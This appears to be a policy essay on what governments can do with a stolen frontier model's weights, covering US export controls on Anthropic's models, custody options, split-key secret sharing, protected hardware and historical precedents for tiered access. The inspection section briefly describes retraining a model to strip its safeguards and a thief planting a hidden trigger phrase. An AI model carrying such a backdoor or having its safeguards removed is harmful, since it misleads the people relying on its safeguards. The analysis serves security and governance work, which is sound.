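Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order had a sound legal basis. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

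A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, but someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights. BIS has said that potential access is not a release, which would weaken an argument Commerce might make that users can distill a model from its answers. BIS rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

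The order also affected other companies. Legion, an American legal-technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It called the harm from losing Fable "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. On 26 June Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The partners were major US firms and government agencies.

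Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The company had agreed to work with the government on security protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity involving them. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose licensing, according to *Anthropic Export Controls*, in which The AZB, a minor outlet, paraphrases the letter. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion then dropped its suit. No court had yet decided whether the order was lawful.

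### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The doubts about the June order mostly concern remote use, and export law fits the weights themselves much better. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" because they are the actual technology, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release. A developer that sent its weights to a foreign government would therefore struggle to argue that it had exported nothing.

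The United States briefly had a rule for this situation. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models to its control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Exports to every destination needed a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for 18 foreign destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for the rest, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

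Under the rule, the United States also claimed authority over some weights produced abroad. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a new "foreign direct product" rule that covers these weights. Rules of this type treat an item made abroad as subject to US law because its makers used American technology.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the January rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control list's only entry specifically for frontier weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce can still require a licence by letter, as it did in June, or rely on its general restrictions on particular countries, recipients and military uses.

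### Whether export controls follow a stolen copy

If the finding state wants to give a third country its copy of an American model, an order like the June letter would not prevent the transfer. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it, and neither the thief nor the finding state would have received one.

Putting the weights on the control list would give the US a broader claim, at least in principle. The US claims authority over American-origin technology wherever it is, so moving it between foreign countries can require a US licence. Under the 2025 rule, Washington could have argued that the state that found the weights needed US permission to share them, even with a close ally. That argument would be weaker if the thief had already posted the weights for anyone to download, because the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, according to Harvard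 Law Review.

The United States could not enforce that claim inside the finding state. In the *Lotus* case in 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless international law permits it. The finding state would reply that its own law governs what its police do with seized evidence. In any case, leaving the copy in an evidence store would not be an export.

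R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work in practice only where there are physical chokepoints, such as inventories that inspectors can track by serial number. A stolen file has already passed any chokepoint its home state had. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from an earlier review of policy on openly available weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, warns that the risks will persist unless other countries able to develop such models adopt similar restrictions.

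The United States has more influence over the chips needed to run the model. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It applies even to foreign operators that did not import the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to particular recipients. Washington could try to use that power to withhold chips from a government that refused to give up a copy, though published accounts of the rule do not mention stolen weights. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule, because Congress has not passed the bill that would extend export controls to remote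 access.

Export controls bind the developer more reliably than any other party. Suppose the police ask an American company to send its reference weights to a trusted examiner abroad. If Commerce has told the company that those weights need a licence, the company cannot lawfully send them without one. Using an examiner in the United States would avoid the shipment, but letting a foreign expert inspect the weights there could still be a deemed export. The home state could therefore block or delay the comparison that would prove whose model the finding state has, even though it could not make that state hand over the copy.

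## Choosing who holds the weights

Legal claims to a recovered model could take years to settle, and someone has to guard the weights in the meantime. The choice of holder matters because the holder can secretly copy them. Ordinary solid-state drives can copy one gigabyte a second, or a terabyte in less than 17 minutes.

The state that finds the weights can keep them, hand them to the developer or the home state, share custody with other parties, or pass them to an international body. The most useful precedent for splitting custody between a state and an international agency is the handling of the nuclear weapon designs that Libya gave up in 2004.

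### The finding state

Under every arrangement, the state that finds the weights holds them alone at first, if only for a few days. Leaving them there keeps the chain of custody short and avoids a risky transfer. It also keeps the evidence available to a criminal court and avoids handing the weights to the wrong claimant before examiners have identified them.

Other governments have no protection against the state that finds the weights. Its security service could copy the forensic image, and the hash deposited on the day of the seizure would still match, because copying a file does not change its hash.

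Thieves could also steal the model again. Police design evidence stores to keep out burglars and catch dishonest staff, but a foreign intelligence service is much harder to stop. If such a service was behind the original theft, it would already know the model's value.

### The security a holder needs

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues. The report describes a widely used scale of five security levels, each corresponding to a class of attacker that the defences should stop.

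| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's top security level assumes an attacker that can spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. In 2024, RAND judged that developers could not yet stop such an attack and would probably need help from national security agencies. Attackers now have better tools, as Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic showed, so a small group may be able to do what RAND expected of a larger one.

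A stolen frontier model would interest states, so its holder should aim for the top two levels. This is easier for a government that only stores the model than for a developer that sells access to it, because the developer has to keep the weights on many connected machines. The government can leave a drive switched off in a vault and require two people to be present to open it. The main remaining dangers are burglary, bribed staff and the host government. Most of this advantage disappears when someone wants to run the model.

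*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, compared four ways of getting developers to improve their security, drawing on seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Only standards that Congress made compulsory rated high for security, and the report credited only these with defending against nation-states. Authorisation for companies that sell AI to the federal government rated medium, an industry-run certificate medium-low, and voluntary cooperation low.

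These ratings are judgements about schemes the researchers sketched themselves, but they still suggest that a custody agreement should set its own security terms rather than rely on the rules the holder already follows. The compulsory scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline includes in-person inspections, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and penetration tests, in which government specialists try to break in. All four would suit a government vault as well as a company's data centre.

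### The developer or the home state

The developer already has the model, so it gains nothing by copying the file. Returning the seized copy to the developer also limits how many people see a trade secret. But the developer has lost the weights once and may want to play down how it happened. If it takes the server too, other governments will have to rely on its account of the theft. The police should therefore finish identifying the model and extract the logs before anything leaves the building.

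The developer's home government may never have had the weights. The US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the order did not give it a copy of the weights. A state that finds the weights and sends them to the home government may be giving that government a model the developer would have refused to hand over. A developer in a dispute with its own government might prefer that the weights stay in a foreign evidence store.

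Developers sometimes willingly give their home government a copy of their model weights. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. Keating (2026) reports this in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

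The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had described a plan to work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or a related model there. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network. Its announcement doesn't describe how the weights arrived, so the detail about the briefcases relies on Keating's account.

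The delivery shows that a developer and a government can move a frontier model without sending it over a network. When a recovered copy is moved, the courier should carry only an encrypted drive and the sender should deliver the key separately, so that a thief who takes the drive can't use the weights. The recipient can then check the file's hash before anyone signs for it.

The Los Alamos case is an imperfect guide to handling a recovered copy, because OpenAI chose the recipient and the weights stayed in OpenAI's home country. Still, it shows that delivering weights to one machine can give several institutions access, since Venado serves researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. An agreement that gives custody to "the home state" should therefore name the building, the machine and the people who may use it.

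### Libya's nuclear weapon designs

In December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up a secret nuclear weapons programme. Two years earlier, the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied it with documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

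Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, then said that it would verify Libya's nuclear activities by itself, while American officials insisted on a major role for American and British experts. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*, ElBaradei announced a settlement on 19 January 2004 under which the agency would do the verification and the United States and Britain would remove the weapons-related materials from Libya.

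The weapon designs went to the United States later that month under IAEA seal, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004) reports that American experts were to open them in Washington with UN officials present. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports that the agency also obtained an assurance that the documents would remain available to it, including for forensic analysis, until it had verified that Libya's declarations were correct and complete.

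The arrangement separated physical possession from what was in effect legal custody. The United States stored the papers, but the agency used its seal to control when anyone could open them and kept the right to examine them. Libya no longer had possession or custody. The United States was a sensible choice for storage because it had been building nuclear weapons for almost sixty years and had less to learn from the designs than almost any other state. The developer is the holder with the least to learn from stolen weights.

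By August 2004 the agency was using its rights to study the documents and find out when they were printed and where the paper came from, according to a second IAEA report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). The agency was also analysing the full inventory of Libyan centrifuge equipment held in the United States, to judge whether Libya had declared everything and to trace the suppliers. In September 2008 the weapon documents were still under seal outside Libya. Switzerland instead destroyed the designs it found from the same network.

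A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since an inspector closed it, but not what happened before then. According to the Acronym Institute, Libya gave Britain and the United States copies of the weapon documents before the agency's visit in December 2003, so both governments had the contents before the agency sealed anything.

Electronic files made the problem worse. Libya later gave the IAEA a hard drive and two compact disks. One disk held a full set of drawings for one type of centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, along with assembly and test manuals. The other held similar material for a more advanced type. Libya said it had received no weapon designs in electronic form and had no other weapon documents. The IAEA wrote that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove such statements. In 2008 the IAEA reported that much of the Khan network's sensitive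 information, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form, so the sealed papers were only one set of the information in circulation.

A seal does even less for model weights, because someone may have copied the file first, and the copy has no equivalent of dated print or traceable paper. Seals can still prevent later copying if an inspector arrives early and seals every drive that holds the file. In the invented case, the file is already in four places: the server, the forensic image, its backup and the working copy. If the inspector seals only the server, the police can keep using the other three.

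### Joint custody with a split key

The simplest form of joint custody is a vault with two locks, with one government holding the key to each. The state that controls the building can drill through both. Secret sharing is much harder to defeat, because it splits a cryptographic key between the parties. It works as follows:

1. A computer picks a random key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the weights with it. The parties now have to protect 32 bytes of secret instead of a terabyte.
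2. The computer chooses a random curve that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the key's value. If two holders should be enough to open the file, the curve is a straight line. If it takes three, the curve is a parabola, and larger numbers need more complicated curves.
3. Each holder receives one point on the curve as its share. The computer then erases the key and the curve.
4. When enough holders combine their points, they can reconstruct the curve and read off the key.

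Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders may open the file. The computer draws a line that starts at 7 at position 0 and rises by a randomly chosen amount, here 4, at each step. This makes the shares 11 at position 1, 15 at position 2 and 19 at position 3. The first two holders can compare their shares to find that the line rises by 4, then subtract 4 from 11 to get 7. A holder with only the first share can't work out the key, because a line through that point could start at any number. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large prime, so the size of a share gives no hint of the key.

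The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979. Holders who are one share short learn nothing about the key from their shares, however much computing power they have. They could still attack the encryption itself, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to break a standard 256-bit cipher such as AES.

The parties must decide how many shares are needed to open the file. Requiring fewer makes it easier for a few holders to act without the rest, while requiring more lets a few holders block everyone else and raises the risk that lost shares will make the file impossible to open.

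| Rule | Holders needed to open | Holders needed to block | Shares the group can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The six-of-nine rule follows from a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint government project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. MacAskill modelled the project largely on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

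MacAskill wants to prevent the United States, which would host half of the project's computing power, from seizing control once the project succeeds. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt its weights and give each founding member a part, and two-thirds of those members would have to agree before the weights could be opened. The leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than a finished publication and expects many of its details to be wrong.

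Under this rule, the five English-speaking members, which already share intelligence, would be one short of the six needed to open the weights. The other four, which MacAskill includes for their role in making chips, could block this if they all refused.

A split key would also give the members more equal power than the project's voting system. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority, but its share of the key would count the same as New Zealand's. Six of the other founding members could rebuild the key without American consent, even if the voting rules forbade it.

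A recovered model would probably have fewer custodians. The finding state, the home state and the developer could each hold one share. If any two shares were enough to open the file, the home state and the developer could open it against the finding state's wishes. Requiring all three would prevent this, but any custodian could then block access permanently by destroying its share. The developer would lose nothing under this rule, since it has the original and doesn't need to open the copy.

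Someone also has to store the encrypted file. That party cannot read it but can delete or withhold it. Each custodian could keep its own encrypted copy to avoid this, but every copy becomes a usable model if the key leaks, so the copy register should list them all.

Secret sharing controls only the copies that the parties encrypt, which limits its value for stolen weights. MacAskill's project could encrypt its models from the start, but the police in the invented case found a readable file and made three more copies before any foreign government could send an observer. Even if the parties encrypted one copy and watched the police erase the rest, they would still rely on the police to tell them how many copies existed.

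The computer that creates the key is another weak point, because it briefly holds the whole key. The parties should inspect it beforehand, keep it off every network and destroy its storage afterwards.

### Running the model on protected hardware

When the custodians agree to run the model, they have to rebuild the key on a computer. On an ordinary machine, whoever controls the computer can save the key and the decrypted weights, so a six-of-nine rule would ensure joint agreement only for the first use.

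Trusted execution environments, which Scher and Thiergart discuss as a way to check compliance with AI treaties, could in principle solve this problem because they hide their contents even from the computer's owner. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip. When the chip loads a program, it calculates the program's hash and signs the hash with this key, a step called attestation.

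Each custodian checks the signature and confirms that the hash belongs to the program everyone has approved. It then sends its share of the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the chip. The chip rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and returns only the model's answers. If the program never saves the key, the key disappears when the power goes off, and the custodians have to agree again before the next session. The connections between the chips that run the model need the same protection.

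The main difficulty is that the state hosting the machine can examine the hardware for as long as it likes. In October 2025 academic researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a computer's memory and extracted secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, in an attack called TEE.fail. A government laboratory could spend far more. Until the hardware improves, the custodians would need their own guards beside the machine whenever it was running.

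Custodians also have to trust the manufacturer, because anyone with its signing keys could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are American, so a government that wanted protection from the United States would depend on American companies for the signature that identifies a protected machine. The approved program should also limit how many questions it answers, to hinder distillation.

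Split keys are therefore much better suited to storing a model while governments argue about it than to letting them study it together.

### An international body

An international body could keep any one government from controlling the model and give countries outside the agreement more confidence in it. No existing body appears to have a mandate to hold AI weights. In Libya, the IAEA had trained inspectors, long experience with seals and a treaty that Libya had joined. A new body would lack these advantages, and even with them the IAEA left the weapon designs in the United States.

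Forethought discusses similar trade-offs for an international project to build AI. MacAskill expects a project led by the United Nations to have more legitimacy than the coalition of democracies he proposes and a better chance of including China, but he thinks it would be less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. More participants could also make the project harder to secure.

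Governments might find it easier to agree on a body that only stored recovered models, because it would ask less of them. It would still employ people from many countries, some of whom might spy for their governments. Its vault would also have to be on some state's territory, and that state's soldiers could enter it. Splitting the encryption key among the member governments would reduce this danger if they kept their shares at home, because the host would then seize only an encrypted file.

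No such body is likely to be ready when the police in the invented case seize the server. The police could instead invite an inspector from a third country to seal all four copies, and leave the copies where they are while the governments negotiate. If the developer and the home state agreed, the parties could later encrypt one copy under a three-of-three key and keep the others sealed until the criminal case ended. The police should call the inspector before their examiners make a working copy, so there is one fewer drive to seal.

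## Deciding which governments get a copy and which get less

While the copies are under seal, the governments can negotiate over who may study the model and how closely. The victors of the Second World War faced a similar question about what they captured from Germany. They divided the warships among three navies and sank most of the submarines. Records were easier to share, because one country could keep the originals and another could take a microfilm copy.

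### Dividing the German fleet

Britain and the United States wanted to sink every surviving German submarine, but the Soviet Union asked for a third of them. Waller's *The Potsdam Agreement and the Tripartite Naval Commission* describes the compromise reached at the Potsdam Conference in August 1945. The three powers would keep no more than 30 submarines "for experimental and technical purposes", divide them equally and sink most of the rest. An earlier draft, in the records of the US State Department's Office of the Historian, would have kept the submarines of greatest technical interest without setting a number.

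A Tripartite Naval Commission chose the vessels, and its inspectors visited ports from Canada to Poland. Of the 156 U-boats that had surrendered, the three powers kept 30 and sank 118 by the deadline of 15 February 1946. The other eight, in French and Norwegian ports, were not seaworthy enough to move.

The powers also split the surface fleet. The Soviet Union got the cruiser *Nürnberg*, 10 destroyers and torpedo boats, 15 depot ships and 507 other vessels, according to The Evening Star (1946). Britain got 13 destroyers and torpedo boats, 21 depot ships and 612 other vessels.

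Britain was sympathetic to giving France a share of the U-boats, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Britain still lent France two of its own ten, and the French navy put four others into service, although the three powers had asked other countries to scrap or sink any U-boats left in their ports. Norway also kept four to put into service. Neither France nor Norway was a party to the agreement, and the commission had no authority over them.

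The Soviet Union also kept submarines outside the agreed share for a time. The Red Army had captured 11 unfinished U-boats in Danzig. Soviet officials described them as hulks without machinery, but inspectors who saw nine of them found them 75% complete on average. The Soviet Union argued that the commission had no authority over the boats because the Red Army had captured them during the war. It promised to scrap them, but Waller cites evidence that eight, all of an advanced type, survived until 1947.

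An agreement on stolen weights could fail in the same ways. A government with a copy might lend it to a friendly government, as Britain did with its submarines, and a government left out of the agreement would have no duty to destroy a copy it found for itself. A member might also claim that the agreement did not cover a copy its intelligence service had recovered earlier. These breaches would be harder to detect than Norway's, because a file on a disk is easier to hide than a submarine in a harbour.

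The rule itself also fits weights badly, because refusing one government a copy leaves no more for the others.

### Copying the German records

In May 1945, US Army counterintelligence agents found the Nazi Party's membership files at a paper mill near Munich, where the party leadership had sent them to be pulped. The files became the core of the Berlin Document Center, whose holdings included 10.7 million membership cards and around 600,000 SS personnel files. The United States ran the centre until 1994, when Germany's Federal Archives took it over. The original files stayed in Berlin, and the US National Archives in Washington kept a full set on microfilm.

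The historian Astrid Eckert describes the larger dispute over captured German archives in *The Struggle for the Files* (2012). Britain and the United States had taken large quantities of diplomatic and military records out of Germany. West Germany wanted them back as a matter of sovereignty, while the Western Allies wanted historians to keep their access. Microfilm made a settlement easier because the Allies could return the originals and keep copies.

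This rule suits weights better, because the finding state could give the developer the seized drive and keep a complete working model. Handing over the drive would settle who owns it but not who may use the model. A copy also comes under the law of the place where it is kept. In the case of the Berlin files, researchers had easier access to the film in Washington than to the paper in Berlin, because German privacy law restricted only the paper. Similarly, a court order sealing the weights in the finding state would not bind a laboratory in another country that already had them.

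Sharing copies also increases the risk of theft. A copy of a frontier model can do everything the original can, and a thief needs to breach only one government's security to steal the model. Each government that receives a copy therefore needs its own vault, guards and vetted staff.

Suppose that each government's copy has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, and that thefts are independent. The 2% figure is invented.

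| Governments with a copy | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |

Some governments would be more careful than others. One with a 20% yearly risk of a leak would be more dangerous than nine with a 2% risk each, whose combined risk is about 17%. Giving every ally a copy is therefore no safer than giving one to the ally with the worst security.

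More copies also make a leak harder to trace. The holder could change a few thousand weights in each government's copy, by too little to affect the model's answers, so that a leaked file would show whose copy it was. But two governments could find the differences by comparing their copies, and one government might erase them by retraining or compressing its copy.

The best argument for giving several governments full copies is that a government with sole use of the model gains an advantage over the others. But the others can get most of what they need without a copy of the weights.

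### Four levels of access

A government can receive the holder's findings, query the model under supervision, inspect the weights at the holder's site, or take a full copy. The table shows what a government could learn at each level about the model's capabilities, how someone could misuse the model, and how to defend against that misuse.

| Level | Capability | Misuse | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
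| Findings only | Scores on tests the holder chose | Dangers the holder found and agreed to report | General warnings and lists of flaws to fix |
| Supervised questions | Results of the government's own tests | How well the safeguards resist its own experts | Flaws in its own software |
| Inspection on site | What the model can do without its safeguards | What a thief could add or remove | Fingerprints for recognising other copies |
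| Full copy | Anything it has the chips and time to test | Everything an attacker could do | Private use on its own secret systems |

A public report on a model gives every government that reads it the lowest level of access. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Readers of the report learn that the model can complete such an attack, but not how reliably. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. A government able to run 100 attempts would narrow that range to about 21% to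 40% if 30 succeeded.

Findings are also only as reliable as the holder that reports them, which could test a weakened version of the model or leave out the worst results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), discusses how one state could confirm another's test results without seeing the model. Some of the methods rely on small computer clusters that both sides physically secure, and the paper lists building them among the work still to be done. It warns that the technical methods can probably be circumvented until much more research is done. It adds that a state can verify a score and still not know whether the test measures the danger it cares about.

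With supervised questions, a government can choose its own tests while the holder runs the model. It could ask about attacks in its own language, or check whether the model finds flaws in the software that controls its power stations. But the holder can see the questions, so a government that asked about its power stations would reveal both the software and any flaws the model found. Governments may therefore avoid the questions that matter most to them. The holder would also limit the answers to hinder distillation.

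For an inspection, a government sends experts to the holder's building to work with the weights on a machine that has no outside connection. They can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, then measure what a thief could get from it. They can also look for changes the thief made, such as a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model behave differently, although no known method reliably finds all of these. They can also prepare tests for recognising other copies of the model if they turn up elsewhere.

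The developer has more to lose from an inspection than from supervised questions. Inspectors would see how many layers the model has and how they fit together, trade secrets that are hard to learn from its answers alone. Guards would also have to search everyone who leaves, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte of data.

A government with a full copy can use the model for as long as it likes without anyone else seeing its queries. It can connect the model to secret databases or use it to plan attacks. These are the main reasons to want a full copy rather than an inspection, and also why other governments would object.

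Starting with limited access leaves the holder more options, because it can give a government more access later but cannot reliably take back a full copy. A government that first receives only findings can ask to question the model under supervision if it shows that the findings leave something important unanswered. Once it has a full copy, it has no reason to negotiate over lesser access.

### Iraq's weapons declaration

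In December 2002, the UN Security Council tried giving its members different levels of access to a dangerous document. It had ordered Iraq to declare all its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq submitted the declaration on 7 December. Outlook India's *The Iraqi Declaration* describes it as 11,807 pages long, with about 2,400 pages on the nuclear programme.

The day before, the Council had decided to let UN experts screen the text before its members saw it, but it reversed this decision within two days. UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002) reported that members "with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation" would get the declaration at once. In practice, these were the five permanent members, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States took the unedited declaration to Washington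 and made the copies for the other four, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

The five were also the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, so they had little to learn about building them. The ten elected members got an edited version on 17 December, more than a week later. UNMOVIC, the UN's inspection body for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, edited its part, and the IAEA edited the nuclear part. IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration* describes what the agency cut:

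- information on weapons technology and on turning nuclear material into a weapon
- descriptions of Iraq's attempts to develop that technology or the sensitive equipment for making the material
- anything that could serve as a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or a guide to buying it.

The agency said its cuts were minimal and that it had tried to give members as much information as possible. The elected members could not check this, but the permanent members received both the full and edited versions, so they could see what the inspectors had removed.

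Syria, then an elected member, objected to the arrangement from the start. Its ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, said it went against "every kind of logic" the Council used to work on, Dawn reported. He attended the Council's 19 December discussion of the declaration but did not take part, because the elected members had not received the full text and could not evaluate it, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002).

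The editing also delayed the analysis. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council that some members had received the working version only a day earlier. UNMOVIC had had the full text for a week longer, but its analysts had been fully occupied preparing the edited version, so his own assessment was provisional. His briefing is in the Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19*.

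Inspectors could cut the dangerous pages from Iraq's declaration and leave the rest readable, but nobody can edit weights this way, because a model's ability to attack a network is spread across billions of numbers that it also uses for other things. Researchers can make models "unlearn" a subject, but further training can often restore the knowledge. The equivalent of the edited declaration is an examiners' report that gives the model's test scores and describes the kinds of attack it completed, but omits the working attack code. Different staff should edit the report and test the model, to avoid the delay that Blix described.

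The Council's choice of recipients also works less well for AI. A treaty identified the five states that already had the bomb, but no treaty identifies the states that may have frontier models, and private companies build the leading models. Giving full copies to the states with the least to learn would favour those whose companies already lead, which other states would resent most.

### Iran's nuclear archive

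Israel alone decided who would see the nuclear documents it took from a warehouse in Tehran in early 2018. It took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs, which Israeli officials estimated was a fifth of the archive.

*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that Israel gave the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France full copies of the nuclear files it had taken from Iran. Israel briefed other governments and gave selected documents to researchers and journalists. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of the main documents publicly in April 2018.

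Arnold and colleagues also got less than the whole archive. They travelled to Israel in January 2019, where intelligence officials briefed them, showed them some documents, including a few originals, and gave them copies of others. The officials blurred the details of weapon designs. Some prominent Israelis proposed putting the whole archive online so that more people could analyse it, but Arnold and colleagues strongly advised against this because it contained those designs.

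Each recipient had to decide whether the documents were genuine. Iran denied that they were, and its UN mission called the idea that Iran would leave such files in a random warehouse "laughably absurd". Arnold and colleagues had no authentication experts and no one who read Farsi, so they could not be certain. They found the archive convincing because it was detailed and matched what was already public about Iran's programme. They saw only what the officials had chosen, so they could not tell whether the archive also contained evidence in Iran's favour. They understood that the United States and the IAEA, which had full copies, were each doing their own checks.

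The documents also led to places inspectors could test. Israel Hayom's *How Mossad stole Iran's nuclear playbook* (2025) reports that the documents described a former uranium site at Varamin and a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran where Iran had stored material and equipment from Varamin. IAEA inspectors visited the warehouse in 2019, after Iran had removed most of its contents. The agency later reported uranium particles in samples taken there. These were stronger evidence than the documents alone because they did not depend on Israel.

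The full copies were valuable because they changed what experts believed. In 2015 the IAEA had concluded that Iran's weapons work had not gone beyond doing studies and acquiring some relevant skills. According to Arnold and colleagues, the documents appear to show that Iran had completed a weapon design by 2003 and was preparing to manufacture it. A government that had received only a summary would have had to accept such a large correction without being able to check it.

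Weights are easier to authenticate than paper documents. A government with a full copy can check it against the hash recorded on the day of the seizure, and an inspection team can do the same without taking the file away. Governments that receive only findings can't run this check, so they should ask for an independent examiner to confirm which file the holder tested. They should also ask for the complete list of tests, agreed before testing begins, so that the holder can't report only the results it likes.

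### Which governments got Anthropic's Mythos models

Governments' access to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 is the closest recent example of tiered access to a frontier model, although it involved no stolen copy. Anthropic announced the model in April and restricted it to selected organisations in its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. At first, Anthropic alone decided which governments could join.

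| Government | What it got |
|---|---|
| United States | Use of the model in sensitive departments, including national security ones |
| Britain | AISI tested the first version before release, but did not get Mythos 5.1 before release |
| European Union | Its cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, but had no access to 5.1 |
| Germany | At first, explanations of how the model works but no chance to test it |
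| China | Refusal of an informal request |

In June, Britain was the only government outside the United States known to have had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Germany's federal cybersecurity office had talked with Anthropic but had not tested the model. Germany's position was closer to receiving findings than to asking the model questions under supervision.

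The Chinese request came from a think-tank representative, who asked Anthropic's delegates for access to Claude Mythos on Beijing's behalf at a meeting in Singapore. The delegates refused outright. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, which relays a New York Times report, notes that this was not a formal government request, though governments often use such informal talks to gauge how one would be received.

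The European Union waited longest for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of argument over the type and scope of that access, which the US export order of June complicated further. Mediafax reported that the talks also covered how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model. ENISA thus faced in practice the problem of revealing its own weaknesses to whoever runs the model.

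On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, which had come out nine days earlier. The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

It is unclear how much the law helped. Months earlier, the European Commission had said it would secure access if necessary once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. When it got access, the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

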